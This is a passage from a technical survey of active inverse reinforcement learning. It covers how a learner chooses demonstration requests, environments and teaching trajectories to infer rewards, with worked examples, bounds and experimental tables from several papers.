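The rule fails when the demonstrator chooses at random, because the entropy of the prediction includes the demonstrator's own randomness. This entropy is the first term of the information gain without the second. Bajgar and colleagues built a 6 by 6 grid to show the problem. One corner is a "jail" that the agent can never leave, where all five actions do the same thing. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator therefore picks each action with probability 1/5, whatever the rewards are. The entropy of each choice is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions.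 Over 15 steps the jail scores 34.8 bits, although its information gain is zero.

No other state can have a higher score, so the rule selects the jail as the starting point for a demonstration. That demonstration provides no new information, so the score stays the same and the rule selects the jail again. In the experiments, this continued until the requests ran out.

The same problem can arise in any state with several equally good actions, because the action entropy there stays high even after the learner has understood the state completely. Bajgar and colleagues also found a milder form on random grids, where the rule worked at first but made little progress after about 50 requests.

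### Calculating the gain for whole trajectories

Including the second term avoids the trap, but the obvious way to calculate information gain is slow because the learner would have to compute a new distribution over rewards for every possible answer. Brown and colleagues found that an older information-gain method, in which people criticise a trajectory, took about 866 seconds per request, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

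The second form of the formula avoids this, because it needs only the probability of an answer under each reward. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper that led to the longer study, estimate the gain as follows:

1. Draw some rewards from the current distribution.
2. For each one, simulate a few trajectories from the starting state s, with a demonstrator who has that reward.
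3. For each trajectory, take the logarithm of its probability under the reward that produced it, and subtract the logarithm of its average probability under all the sampled rewards.
4. Average these differences.

A trajectory that is equally probable under every reward contributes nothing, so the jail scores zero. The learner can save time by making rough estimates for all the starting states and then simulating more trajectories only from the promising ones. In the workshop paper, this matched the plain method's results with about half as many simulations. Most of the computing time now goes into sampling rewards after each answer. In the longer study, this sampling took from about 5 seconds on the smallest grid to about 5 minutes on the largest.

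The workshop paper also compares whole trajectories with single actions. One trajectory was more useful than one action, but less useful than asking separately for as many actions as the trajectory contains. The same is true in the running example, where a demonstration from state 1 reveals the choice in 1.83 states on average and yields 1.55 bits, while asking separately for the actions in states 1 and 2 yields 1.86 bits. The learner can pick both of those states, whereas the demonstrator decides where a trajectory goes. The better form therefore depends on how much more effort separate answers take.

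### Information about regret

Some information about the reward doesn't help the apprentice act. Once it is clear that the apprentice should walk around lava, for example, learning exactly how unpleasant lava is won't improve its behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues therefore developed a second rule, PAC-EIG, which targets information that is useful for acting. The name combines "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which here means that the apprentice's regret is below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and "expected information gain" (EIG).

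The direct approach would be to choose the request that lowers the apprentice's expected regret the most. But the learner would then have to update the distribution, find a new policy and evaluate it for every possible answer to every request. Seeking information about the size of the current regret takes less computation, but it can fail completely. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth 50 and −100, in an unknown order. An apprentice that maximises its expected return takes the 0, because a guess between the others averages −25. Its regret is then certainly 50, so the rule assigns no value to asking, although one answer from a reliable demonstrator would show which action is worth 50.

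PAC-EIG compares the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. For every state and every alternative action, the comparison has one of three results:

- "correct", if the alternative is no better than the apprentice's action;
- "approximately correct", if it is better by less than (1 − γ)ε;
- "not correct", if it is better by at least (1 − γ)ε.

The factor 1 − γ is there because small losses add up. An apprentice that gives up less than (1 − γ)ε at every step loses less than (1 − γ)ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε in total. The learner picks the starting state whose demonstration it expects to give the most information about these results. While it is still learning, it assumes that the apprentice takes the action most likely to be best, instead of the one with the highest expected return. In the example with 50 and −100, that means provisionally choosing one of the two uncertain actions,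 which leaves uncertainty that a demonstration can reduce.

PAC-EIG treats all states as equally important. A weighted version multiplies each possible loss by the state's occupancy frequency under the apprentice's policy, so mistakes count less in states the apprentice rarely visits and are ignored in states it never visits.

### How the rules compare

Bajgar and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of grid, with 16 random seeds for each and up to 150 requests. The agent could move in four directions or stay, and γ was 0.9.

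| Environment | What was unknown | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 with a jail, whole trajectories | rewards of three types of obstacle | both information-gain rules found an optimal policy within 10 requests for all 16 seeds; action entropy learned nothing |
| 10 by 10, apprentice starts in one of two states, single actions | a separate reward for every cell | weighted PAC-EIG reached zero regret by request 50; the other rules lagged behind |
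| 8 by 8, apprentice may start anywhere, single actions or short trajectories | a separate reward for every cell | both information-gain rules did well, and ActiveVaR roughly matched them on single actions |

On the 10 by 10 grid, the unweighted PAC-EIG did no better than ActiveVaR or information gain about the reward. The weighted version's advantage came from the weighting, as Bajgar and colleagues say. ActiveVaR searches for the highest risk from any state, including states where the apprentice will never start, so the comparison is more a test of using the starting distribution than of information gain against risk. Nobody has shown that a weighted version of ActiveVaR would do worse than weighted PAC-EIG.

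On the 8 by 8 grid, where every starting state counted equally, the rule based on information about the reward and the rule based on information about regret did about equally well, both at learning the reward and at acting well. Bajgar and colleagues call ActiveVaR a strong option despite their objection to it. For single-action requests it seems a sensible default, since it is simple and its score is in the same units as the reward.

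All of these demonstrators were simulated. They were Boltzmann-rational, the learner was given their exact β, and their rewards were drawn from the learner's prior. The previous section showed how misleading a wrong model of mistakes can be, and active learning could make this worse. If the learner's model wrongly explains why people behave oddly in some state, it may keep requesting demonstrations from that state. These experiments don't test whether this happens.

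### How many demonstrations are enough

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck as action entropy does. The argument runs as follows:

- Suppose that no policy meets the PAC condition yet. Then there is some state in which the apprentice's action is worse than the best one by at least (1 − γ)ε, with probability at least δ/|S|.
- In the same state, the apprentice's action is also the best one with probability at least 1/|A|, because the apprentice picks the action most likely to be best.
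- A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves differently in the two cases, so watching it there must yield at least some minimum amount of information.
- The learner started with a finite amount of uncertainty about the comparisons, so it can gain that minimum only a finite number of times.

Dividing the largest possible uncertainty by the smallest possible gain limits the expected number of requests to

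4 ln 3 × |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²).

The bound is extremely loose, and Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that it is tight. For the 10 by 10 grid, with 5 actions, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the learner starts with at most 3,170 bits of uncertainty and the guaranteed gain is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per request, so the bound is about 9 × 10¹² demonstrations. In the experiment, the weighted version met the same condition after about 50 demonstrations.

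The gap arises because the proof assumes the worst case at every stage: the risk is spread as thinly as possible over 100 states, each answer bears on only one comparison, and the learner never benefits from the way one reward affects many states. The bound is therefore no help in planning how many requests to make, but it does show that requests remain useful until the apprentice is reliable, provided that the demonstrator fits the model.

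Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. That claim needs some caution, since they don't discuss *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013), which applied generalised binary search to choosing demonstrations twelve years earlier. In generalised binary search, the learner asks whichever question splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly.

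### When the learner has to walk there

So far the learner has known the transition probabilities and could ask about any state. A robot in an unfamiliar building, however, has to find out where the corridors lead, and it can ask about a junction only by going there. Lindner and colleagues study this case with AceIRL, a method in which the learner explores and the demonstrator says what it would do in each state the learner reaches.

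A demonstrator's advice is hard to interpret if the learner doesn't know the environment. In one illustration, four paths lead to different objects, and a person recommends the path to a carrot when another leads to treasure. The person may prefer carrots, or may prefer treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. The learner can't tell which until it has tried the treasure path.

AceIRL has no prior over rewards. It keeps an upper bound on the error in its reward estimate for each state, action and time step. This bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. The greedy version treats the bound as a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible, so the learner goes where the reward is most uncertain.

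The greedy version has two weaknesses. It can plan many visits to a state where the uncertainty has been high, even if one visit would be enough. It also tries to evaluate every policy, including obviously bad ones. The full version predicts how much each exploration plan would reduce the uncertainty, and considers only policies that might still be optimal. Finding the best plan is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

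For a task of H steps, both versions need at most on the order of H⁵|S||A|/ε² samples, ignoring logarithms and the scale of the rewards. This is the same order as for a learner that can jump to any state and sample there. The full version also has a second bound, which is lower when the best actions are much better than the alternatives.

Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to bring regret below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies, averaged over 50 seeds. For the first two environments, the table shows results where the learner explored for 50 episodes between updates to its plan. For the other two, it updated its plan after every episode.

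| Environment | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full | Jumping to any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,900 |
| Double chain | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,980 |
| Chain | 161 | 153 | 142 | 78 |
| Grid | 45 | 46 | 48 | 43 |

The full version needed far fewer samples than random exploration where the informative states were far away, but no fewer on the grid, where random exploration soon reached every state. Greedy exploration did worse than random on the four paths. Having to walk between states increased the number of samples far more than any difference between exploration rules, since a learner that could jump to any state needed about a sixth as many samples as the full version in the first two environments.

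Updating the plan more often also reduced the number of samples needed. With 200 episodes between updates instead of 50, the full version needed 16,160 samples on the four paths and the greedy version needed 52,000. Every sample in these experiments included a recommendation from the demonstrator, and no person would answer 10,000 such questions. However, the simulated demonstrator always gave the same answer in the same situation, so a learner designed to use this could ask once per situation and otherwise explore without help.

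## Choosing the environment in which the demonstrator acts

Once the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, it can learn more only by changing where the actions lead, so that the demonstrator faces a new choice.

In the running example, if we ignore scale and constants, only one number is still unknown:

x = (r₂ − r₁)/(r₃ − r₁).

The number x gives the position of state 2's reward on a scale where state 1's reward is 0 and state 3's is 1. The Bellman inequalities allow any x from −1 to 1. Choosing a starting state only determines which of the existing comparisons the demonstrator makes, and the demonstrator's choice in those comparisons changes at x = −1 and x = 1. New transitions combine the three rewards in different proportions, so the choice can change at a value of x between −1 and 1.

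### Halving the interval

Suppose the true rewards are (0, 0.3, 1), so x = 0.3, and the demonstrator makes no mistakes. The learner can offer it the earlier choice between staying in state 2 for ever and gambling on state 3 at the risk of state 1, now with a winning probability of p instead of 1/4. Staying is at least as good when

r₂ ≥ pr₃ + (1 − p)r₁, which is the same as x ≥ p.

The learner chooses which number to compare x with by setting p. At p = 0, the demonstrator chooses between staying in state 2 forever and staying in state 1 forever.

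| Request | p | Demonstrator's choice | Remaining range of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stay | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | gamble | 0 to 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | stay | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/8 | gamble | 1/4 to 3/8 |

Each request halves the interval, so eight requests would narrow it to less than 0.01. Under the normal prior, the first four reduce the share of reward directions that fit from 1/4 to about 2%.

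If the demonstrator had preferred state 1 at the first request, x would be negative and state 1 would lie between the other two. The learner would then offer a choice between staying in state 1 forever and a gamble between states 3 and 2. If the gamble leads to state 3 with probability q, it is better than state 1 when x is above −q/(1 − q), so setting q = 1/3 tests whether x is above −1/2.

A request that halves the interval can yield less than one bit of information. Under the normal prior, x is positive for two thirds of the rewards that remain, so the first request yields 0.92 bits. A gamble with p = 0.27 would have yielded a full bit.

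The search also depends on the demonstrator never making a mistake. If it stays by accident at p = 1/2, the learner searches between 1/2 and 1, the demonstrator correctly takes every later gamble, and the interval shrinks toward 1/2. A run of identical answers is a warning sign, but the learner can recover only by repeating an earlier request. Mistakes are also most likely when the two options are close in value, as they are at the end of a precise search. At p = 3/8, staying is worth 0.6 and the gamble 0.75, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the gamble only 54% of the time. It would get all four answers right about one time in nine.

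### When the learner can set any task

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used binary search in environments with any number of states, assuming the learner can choose any transitions. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simpler version in which the learner can also add a known reward to each state. They treat a person's reward in a task as the sum of a private part, which is the same in every task, and a public part, which is specific to the task. For a self-driving car, the public part might reward parallel parking, while the private part penalises boxing in the neighbours.

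The construction uses one environment throughout. It has a reference state where the private reward is zero and which the demonstrator can never leave. In every other state, one action keeps the demonstrator there for ever and the other moves it to the reference state. The learner adds a reward to each of these other states, and the demonstrator stays if the private and added rewards sum to more than zero. The learner raises or lowers each added reward after each task, so it runs a separate binary search for every state at the same time. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

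The number of tasks is so small because a demonstration here means the demonstrator's full occupancy frequencies, starting from a random state. A single recording shows the choice in only one state, so with 3,000 states the learner would need at least 2,999 recordings for each of the seven tasks.

A payment in known units also fixes the scale of the rewards, which the gambles cannot do because their answers depend only on x. Amin and colleagues prove that two private rewards lead to the same behaviour in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. This relies on the person valuing the payment exactly as the learner assumes.

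Few learners can build whatever environment they want, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that has a fixed collection of environments and can run only a few experiments. The learner tries to choose the environments that will leave the smallest set of rewards consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour.

### When someone else sets the tasks

An assistant usually cannot choose its tasks. In the second setting that Amin and colleagues study, an adversary may choose each environment and its public reward. The agent proposes a policy, and if that policy is more than ε worse than the best one, the person counts it as a mistake and demonstrates what to do instead.

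Their algorithm limits the number of mistakes by keeping an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball, around all the private rewards that are still possible:

1. For each new task, the agent follows the policy that is best for the reward at the centre of the ellipsoid.
2. If the person demonstrates a better policy, the agent has found an error in its estimate. The demonstrated policy earns more under the true reward but no more under the central one.
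3. This gives a linear inequality whose boundary passes through the centre, so the agent can discard half of the ellipsoid.
4. The agent draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues.

With d unknown rewards, each mistake divides the volume by at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))). The cuts never remove rewards within ε/2 of the true one, so the volume cannot shrink indefinitely. The agent therefore makes at most

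2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however the adversary chooses the tasks. The running example has two unknown rewards once we fix one state at zero. If ε is a loss of 0.1 per step, the limit is 48 mistakes. With 100 states it is about 119,000.

A better algorithm might make fewer mistakes, but the number would still grow with d. Amin and colleagues show that an adversary can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes by asking about one state at a time and setting the public reward so that either answer is equally likely to be right. Freedom to choose tasks is therefore valuable, because it lets the learner ask about all the states at once.

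A learner can make few mistakes without knowing the reward. If the adversary repeats one task forever, the agent copies the first demonstration and never errs again, but learns nothing else. In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the payments. This works if different policies spend their time in sufficiently different states. It fails if, for instance, actions have no effect, because every policy then earns the same whatever the payments are.

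If the agent receives recordings instead of full frequencies, the person has to start each demonstration in the state where the agent went wrong. A person who started the task afresh might never reach that state, and the recording would then contain no information about the error. The agent also has to collect a batch of mistakes before each cut so that chance events average out, which multiplies the limit on mistakes by roughly 1/ε².

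### When two environments are enough

All of these methods assume a demonstrator who always picks the better option. A causal entropy demonstrator reveals more, but its policy in one environment still leaves one free value per state. In a second environment, its policy gives another formula for the same reward:

R(s, a) = v₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a)v₁(s′) + α ln π₁(a | s)

R(s, a) = v₂(s) − γ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a)v₂(s′) + α ln π₂(a | s).

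The two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action, which gives |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is determined up to a constant if adding constants to v₁ and v₂ is the only change that preserves these equalities. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coefficients of the unknown values form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair, and the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix is 2|S| − 1.

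In the running example, it is enough to reverse the direction of travel, so that "go" leads from 1 to 3, from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1. Suppose we change v₁ by e₁ and v₂ by e₂ and the two formulas still agree. Staying works the same way in both environments, so e₁(s)/2 = e₂(s)/2 in every state, and both changes are the same function e. Going from state 1 leads to state 2 in one environment and to state 3 in the other, so

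e(1) − e(2)/2 = e(1) − e(3)/2,

which means e(2) = e(3). Going from state 2 gives e(3) = e(1) in the same way. Only constants are left, so the two policies together determine the rewards for all six pairs of a state and an action, up to a constant.

Most pairs of environments seem to pass this test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and five actions, and all passed. So did a 100-state grid at two levels of random movement. Observing two demonstrators with different discount factors in one environment can also be enough. This requires the same condition as determining a reward that depends only on states from one environment, and the running example meets it.

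The test always fails if some part of the state changes independently of the agent, as the weather does. Someone may love sunny days but can't produce more of them, so this preference never affects their decisions. Adding environments with other climates doesn't help. Economic models often contain such variables, for example shocks to productivity.

This ambiguity does no harm in a new environment where the weather is still beyond the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for whether every reward that fits the first two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third. In a 400-state grid where wind pushed the agent, no number of demonstrators could determine the reward. But after four demonstrators acted under different wind patterns, a fifth added no information, and the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new pattern.

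In a model of a firm's investment, also with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. The recovered reward still transferred to an economy with far larger shocks. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the data determined it exactly.

### How different the environments must be

A rank test gives only a yes or no answer, and with a finite number of recordings a yes can be almost useless. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show this with two environments that have the same two rooms, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step. In the first environment, the demonstrator's actions have no effect on which room comes next. In the second, one action in the room without this reward makes staying there slightly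 more likely, and nothing else the demonstrator does has any effect.

The pair passes the rank test however small that effect is. If the effect changes the probability by 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, a causal entropy demonstrator with α = 1 picks the better action in the bad room 50.2% of the time. If it preferred the bad room, it would pick the same action 49.8% of the time. Distinguishing these two preferences takes tens of thousands of visits. A learner that infers the opposite preference still has a reward that explains both demonstrators almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can leave the good room at any time, an agent with the wrong reward leaves on 64% of its visits, while the demonstrator would leave on 34%.

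Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use an angle to measure how different two environments are. For each environment, the changes to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal form a flat space through the origin. With behaviour from both environments, only the changes that lie in both spaces remain hidden. Small errors in the data matter little if the spaces cross at a wide angle, but they can move the crossing point a long way if the spaces are nearly parallel. Adding a constant to the reward is a change that lies in both spaces, so the smallest angle between them is always zero, and the relevant measure is the next one, the second principal angle θ.

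They prove that if both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then the regret from using that reward in any other environment is at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the type of randomness, the size of the rewards and the environment. The regret here includes the bonus for unpredictability.

In the running example, reversing the direction of travel gives an angle of 12.5°. Swapping the two actions, so that "stay" moves the agent on and "go" keeps it in place, gives 51°. With the same constants, the larger angle makes the bound about 16 times smaller. Both changes pass the rank test, but the swap changes where both actions lead, while the reversal changes only where "go" leads.

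The formula's constants are too large for it to give useful predictions. With rewards up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 1, one factor alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million. But the general pattern held in simulations where two demonstrators moved around a grid, one with a wind blowing north and the other with a wind blowing east. The learner then used the recovered reward with the wind blowing south or with the actions shifted round. Stronger winds made the angle between the demonstrators' environments larger, and the reward transferred better.

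A learner with only one environment can still transfer the reward to very similar ones. The bound for that case grows with the largest angle between the old and new environments. This angle is small when their transition probabilities are close.

### Asking where the learner expects to do worst

A learner can use these conditions to check whether a given pair of environments is good, but not to choose the next environment. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) make this choice by expected regret. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its current distribution over rewards. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this lowest expected regret is highest.

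For the gambles, this rule leads to the same requests as the halving method. If r₁ is fixed at 0 and r₃ at 1, and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the best policy has an expected regret of 0.5 at p = 0 but only 0.125 at p = 1/2, so the learner offers p = 0 first. Once it knows that x is between 0 and 1, p = 1/2 has the highest expected regret, 0.25. Each later request also halves the interval and the highest expected regret.

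If that figure reaches zero, the posterior mean reward gives an optimal policy in every available environment, and the learner can stop. The rule also ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour in any of these environments.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested the method on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could move obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always walked to the nearest goal, so the learner never found out about the other two. When the learner chose the mazes, it located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds. When obstacles were placed randomly, the learner did not find all the goals, and some mazes were impossible to solve.

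For larger problems they used adversarial IRL, a neural-network method that returns a single reward rather than a distribution over rewards. To approximate the distribution, they fitted a separate reward to the demonstrations from each environment and treated these rewards as equally likely. The table shows how well the final rewards worked in ten environments where the learner had seen no demonstrations. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. A score of 100 matches the demonstrator and 0 matches random behaviour.

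| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing the environments clearly helped in the maze and with the swimmer. With the two legged robots, random environments did at least as well, so the gain there came from using several environments rather than from choosing them. The swimmer is a poor test of transfer, because copying the demonstrator's actions scored 130.

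The method needs a lot of computation. To score each environment, the learner must find the best policy there for every reward it has fitted so far, so the total work grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Asking where behaviour is most sensitive to the reward

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, takes a less demanding approach and proves how fast its error falls. The learner has a fixed set of environments, and the goal is to infer a reward that works well even in the environment where it performs worst. The demonstrator follows the causal entropy model with a known α, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

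The method scores an environment by how much the demonstrator's behaviour there would change if the reward changed slightly. A small change in the reward that hardly affects behaviour is hard to detect, even from many recordings. The score is the curvature of the best achievable value as a function of the reward weights, where the value includes the bonus for unpredictability.

The gambles show how this works. Fix r₁ at 0 and r₃ at 1 again, and suppose that α = 0.1, which makes the demonstrator fairly careful. When x rises slightly, the value rises by twice that amount times the chance of staying, so the curvature is twice the rate at which this chance changes. For x = 0.3 the figures are:

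| p | Chance of choosing the better option | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| 3/8 | 0.82 | 6.0 |
| 1/4 | 0.73 | 7.9 |

An observation at p = 1/4 gives about 80 times as much information about x as one at p = 0, where the demonstrator almost always stays for a wide range of x. A demonstrator's errors are most informative when the two options are nearly equal, although errors on these offers lead a binary search to the wrong answer.

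When several weights are unknown, the learner adds up the curvature it has collected so far in each direction. For each environment, it divides the curvature in each direction by this total and takes the largest ratio. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where that ratio is highest. Villin and colleagues call the ratio the information gain, though it isn't measured in bits. They prove that, once the estimate is good enough, the regret in any environment is at most its ratio times a factor that is the same for all environments. The chosen environment is therefore the one with the largest bound on the current estimate's regret.

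The difficulty is that the curvature depends on the true reward. In the table, p = 1/4 is informative because x is 0.3, and if x were 0.9 the learner should offer something else. So the method works in two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations from all the environments in rotation, without using its estimate of the reward.
2. In the active phase, it estimates the reward, calculates the ratios as if this estimate were true, and requests the next demonstration from the environment with the highest ratio. It repeats this after every answer.

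Choosing an environment takes little extra computation, because the learner can reuse the policies it found while estimating the reward. If setting up an environment takes a lot of effort, the learner can request several demonstrations in each one, up to a limit, without weakening the guarantee.

### What the guarantee covers

After the warm-up, the bound on the largest regret in any available environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, ignoring logarithms, where N is the total number of recordings. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For simple rotation, the bound is proportional to the number of environments, because most of the recordings may come from environments that add no information.

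The bound for the active method instead grows with the number of independent directions in which the available environments can reveal the reward. It is therefore lower than the bound for rotation only if there are more environments than directions.

In an environment outside the set, there is a second error that does not shrink with N. It comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones. For example, if nobody can reach the cellar in any of the available buildings, the learner cannot find out whether people like being there unless it adds a building with an accessible cellar.

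### Tests on random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose from ten of these and received one recording per request. The researchers used the angles from the previous work to build sets of environments with different degrees of variety.

If all ten environments revealed the same things about the reward, choosing between them did not help, and even copying the demonstrator was competitive. If every pair was about equally different, the method chose environments almost in rotation. The method helped most in mixed sets, where some environments were similar and others differed from the rest. In these sets, it mostly chose environments whose rewards transferred well to many others, and the most isolated environment, which revealed things that no other did.

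The next table shows the largest regret over 1,000 new environments after 100 recordings, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Highest expected regret | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

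In the evenly varied set, almost all of the improvement came from using more than one environment. In the mixed set, inferring a reward by rotation was barely better than copying actions from one environment, so the choice of environment mattered much more. Skipping the warm-up gave the best result in both columns, although the guarantee requires a warm-up. The researchers had used a third of the requests for it because its proper length depends on the unknown reward, and they conclude that this was too cautious.

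The second test used 100 mazes, each with 49 states and randomly placed walls. Three states in each maze were goals with different rewards. With active choice from the start, 20 recordings gave an inferred reward as good as the one from 100 recordings taken in rotation, one from each maze. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 recordings.

The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked all three goals. These mazes could still be informative, because the learner didn't know in advance that the other squares were all worth the same. When such a maze was otherwise open, the demonstrator wandered at random, and from this the learner could infer that none of the squares the demonstrator could reach was better than the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that unsolvable mazes give no information, which is true of the goals, since the demonstrator can't reach them, but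 not of the other squares.

Random behaviour in the jail of the previous section revealed nothing, because all actions had the same effect. In the open mazes, the actions led to different squares, and a demonstrator that preferred some squares would have gone to them more often.

All these tests used small environments with a finite set of states, rewards that were linear in known features, and simulated demonstrators whose randomness exactly matched the assumed level. If the assumed level is wrong, the bound gains an extra error that depends on how far from optimal the demonstrator appears under the wrong model. The learner must also find an optimal policy for every environment it uses, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features in larger problems, but they haven't tested this.

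The simulated demonstrators also knew each new environment perfectly from their first step. A person in an unfamiliar maze may take a long route because they don't know the short one, and the learner would wrongly infer that they prefer it. Letting people practise before each recording would reduce this problem, but it would also use up some of the time that choosing environments carefully is meant to save.

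## Asking for teaching, comparisons or corrections instead

The requests so far have all been for ordinary behaviour. The learner can instead ask the demonstrator to teach by choosing the behaviour that best conveys the reward. It can also ask for something smaller than a demonstration, such as a choice between two trajectories.

A teacher can be much faster than a learner because it already knows the answer. In the previous section, a learner looked for x = 0.3 by offering gambles, each of which halved an interval that started as −1 to 1. It needed seven requests to get the interval below 0.02. A teacher needs two gambles. It declines the one with p = 0.29 and takes the one with p = 0.31, and the learner concludes that x lies between 0.29 and 0.31.

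### The fewest demonstrations that give every inequality

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, devised a way for a teacher who knows the reward to choose starting states. The teacher samples many possible rewards and calculates, for each start, how many would still fit after a demonstration from there. It picks the start that leaves the fewest, and repeats this until another demonstration would add little. In one of their maps, a short road to the goal crosses penalised ground and a long road avoids it. The best demonstration starts where the two roads are almost equally good, because the choice there shows how large the penalty is. To do as well as a learner taught this way, a learner that saw optimal behaviour from random starts needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on two tasks and about 8 times as many on the other two.

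A teacher that counts the sampled rewards that still fit can stop too early. If it shows two equally good actions in the same state, the inequality between them becomes an equality, which almost no randomly sampled reward satisfies. The count then drops to zero, although many rewards may still fit. In the running example, the demonstrator who tossed a coin in state 2 would cause this by leaving only rewards with r₂ = r₃.

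Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by counting inequalities instead of rewards. Their algorithm, SCOT (set cover optimal teaching), has four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the true reward, and write down the Bellman inequalities that make it optimal.
2. Remove every inequality that follows from the others. A linear program can test each one by dropping it and checking whether the rest still imply it.
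3. Follow the best policy from each possible start, and list the inequalities that each trajectory supplies.
4. Pick the trajectory that supplies the most missing inequalities, and repeat until none are missing.

Here is what each start supplies in the running example, for the original demonstrator with rewards (1, 2, 4) and for one with rewards (2, 0, 3), who stays in state 1:

| Start | Rewards (1, 2, 4): needs r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ and r₃ ≥ r₂ | Rewards (2, 0, 3): needs 2r₁ ≥ r₂ + r₃ and r₃ ≥ r₁ |
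|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | the first |
| 2 | the second | the second |
| 3 | neither | the second |

The original demonstrator needs to give only one demonstration, from state 1, while the other has to give two. Under the normal prior from earlier sections, a teacher needs 1.25 demonstrations on average. A learner that chooses its own starting states needs 1.75, because the first demonstration it requests shows the action in all three states only a quarter of the time.

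Brown and Niekum's example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is in the top left corner, the cell beside it is grey and the others are white. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy from the top right corner is to walk around the grey cell, which takes four steps instead of two. The rewards that explain the full policy are those where the white reward w₀ is at most zero and the grey reward w₁ is at most 2.539w₀. The factor 2.539 comes from comparing the two routes and equals 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³. A demonstration from the top right corner gives both inequalities, while a less well chosen one shows only that grey is no better than white.

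Step 4 doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose one trajectory supplies inequalities 1, 2 and 3, another supplies 4, 5 and 6, and a third supplies 1, 2, 4 and 5. The algorithm takes the third first and then still needs the other two, which would have been enough on their own. Brown and Niekum claim a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but that figure normally applies to how much a fixed number of picks can cover. When the picks must cover every inequality, the usual guarantee for this greedy rule is weaker, and the number of picks may exceed the minimum by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of inequalities. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) gives a logarithmic guarantee of this kind for teaching a learner that copies actions, and proves that finding the minimum there is NP-hard.

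Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, where each demonstration was a single state and action:

| Method | Demonstrations | Wrong actions | Regret | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rewards, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 s |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | none |
| SCOT without step 2 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 s |
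| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 s |

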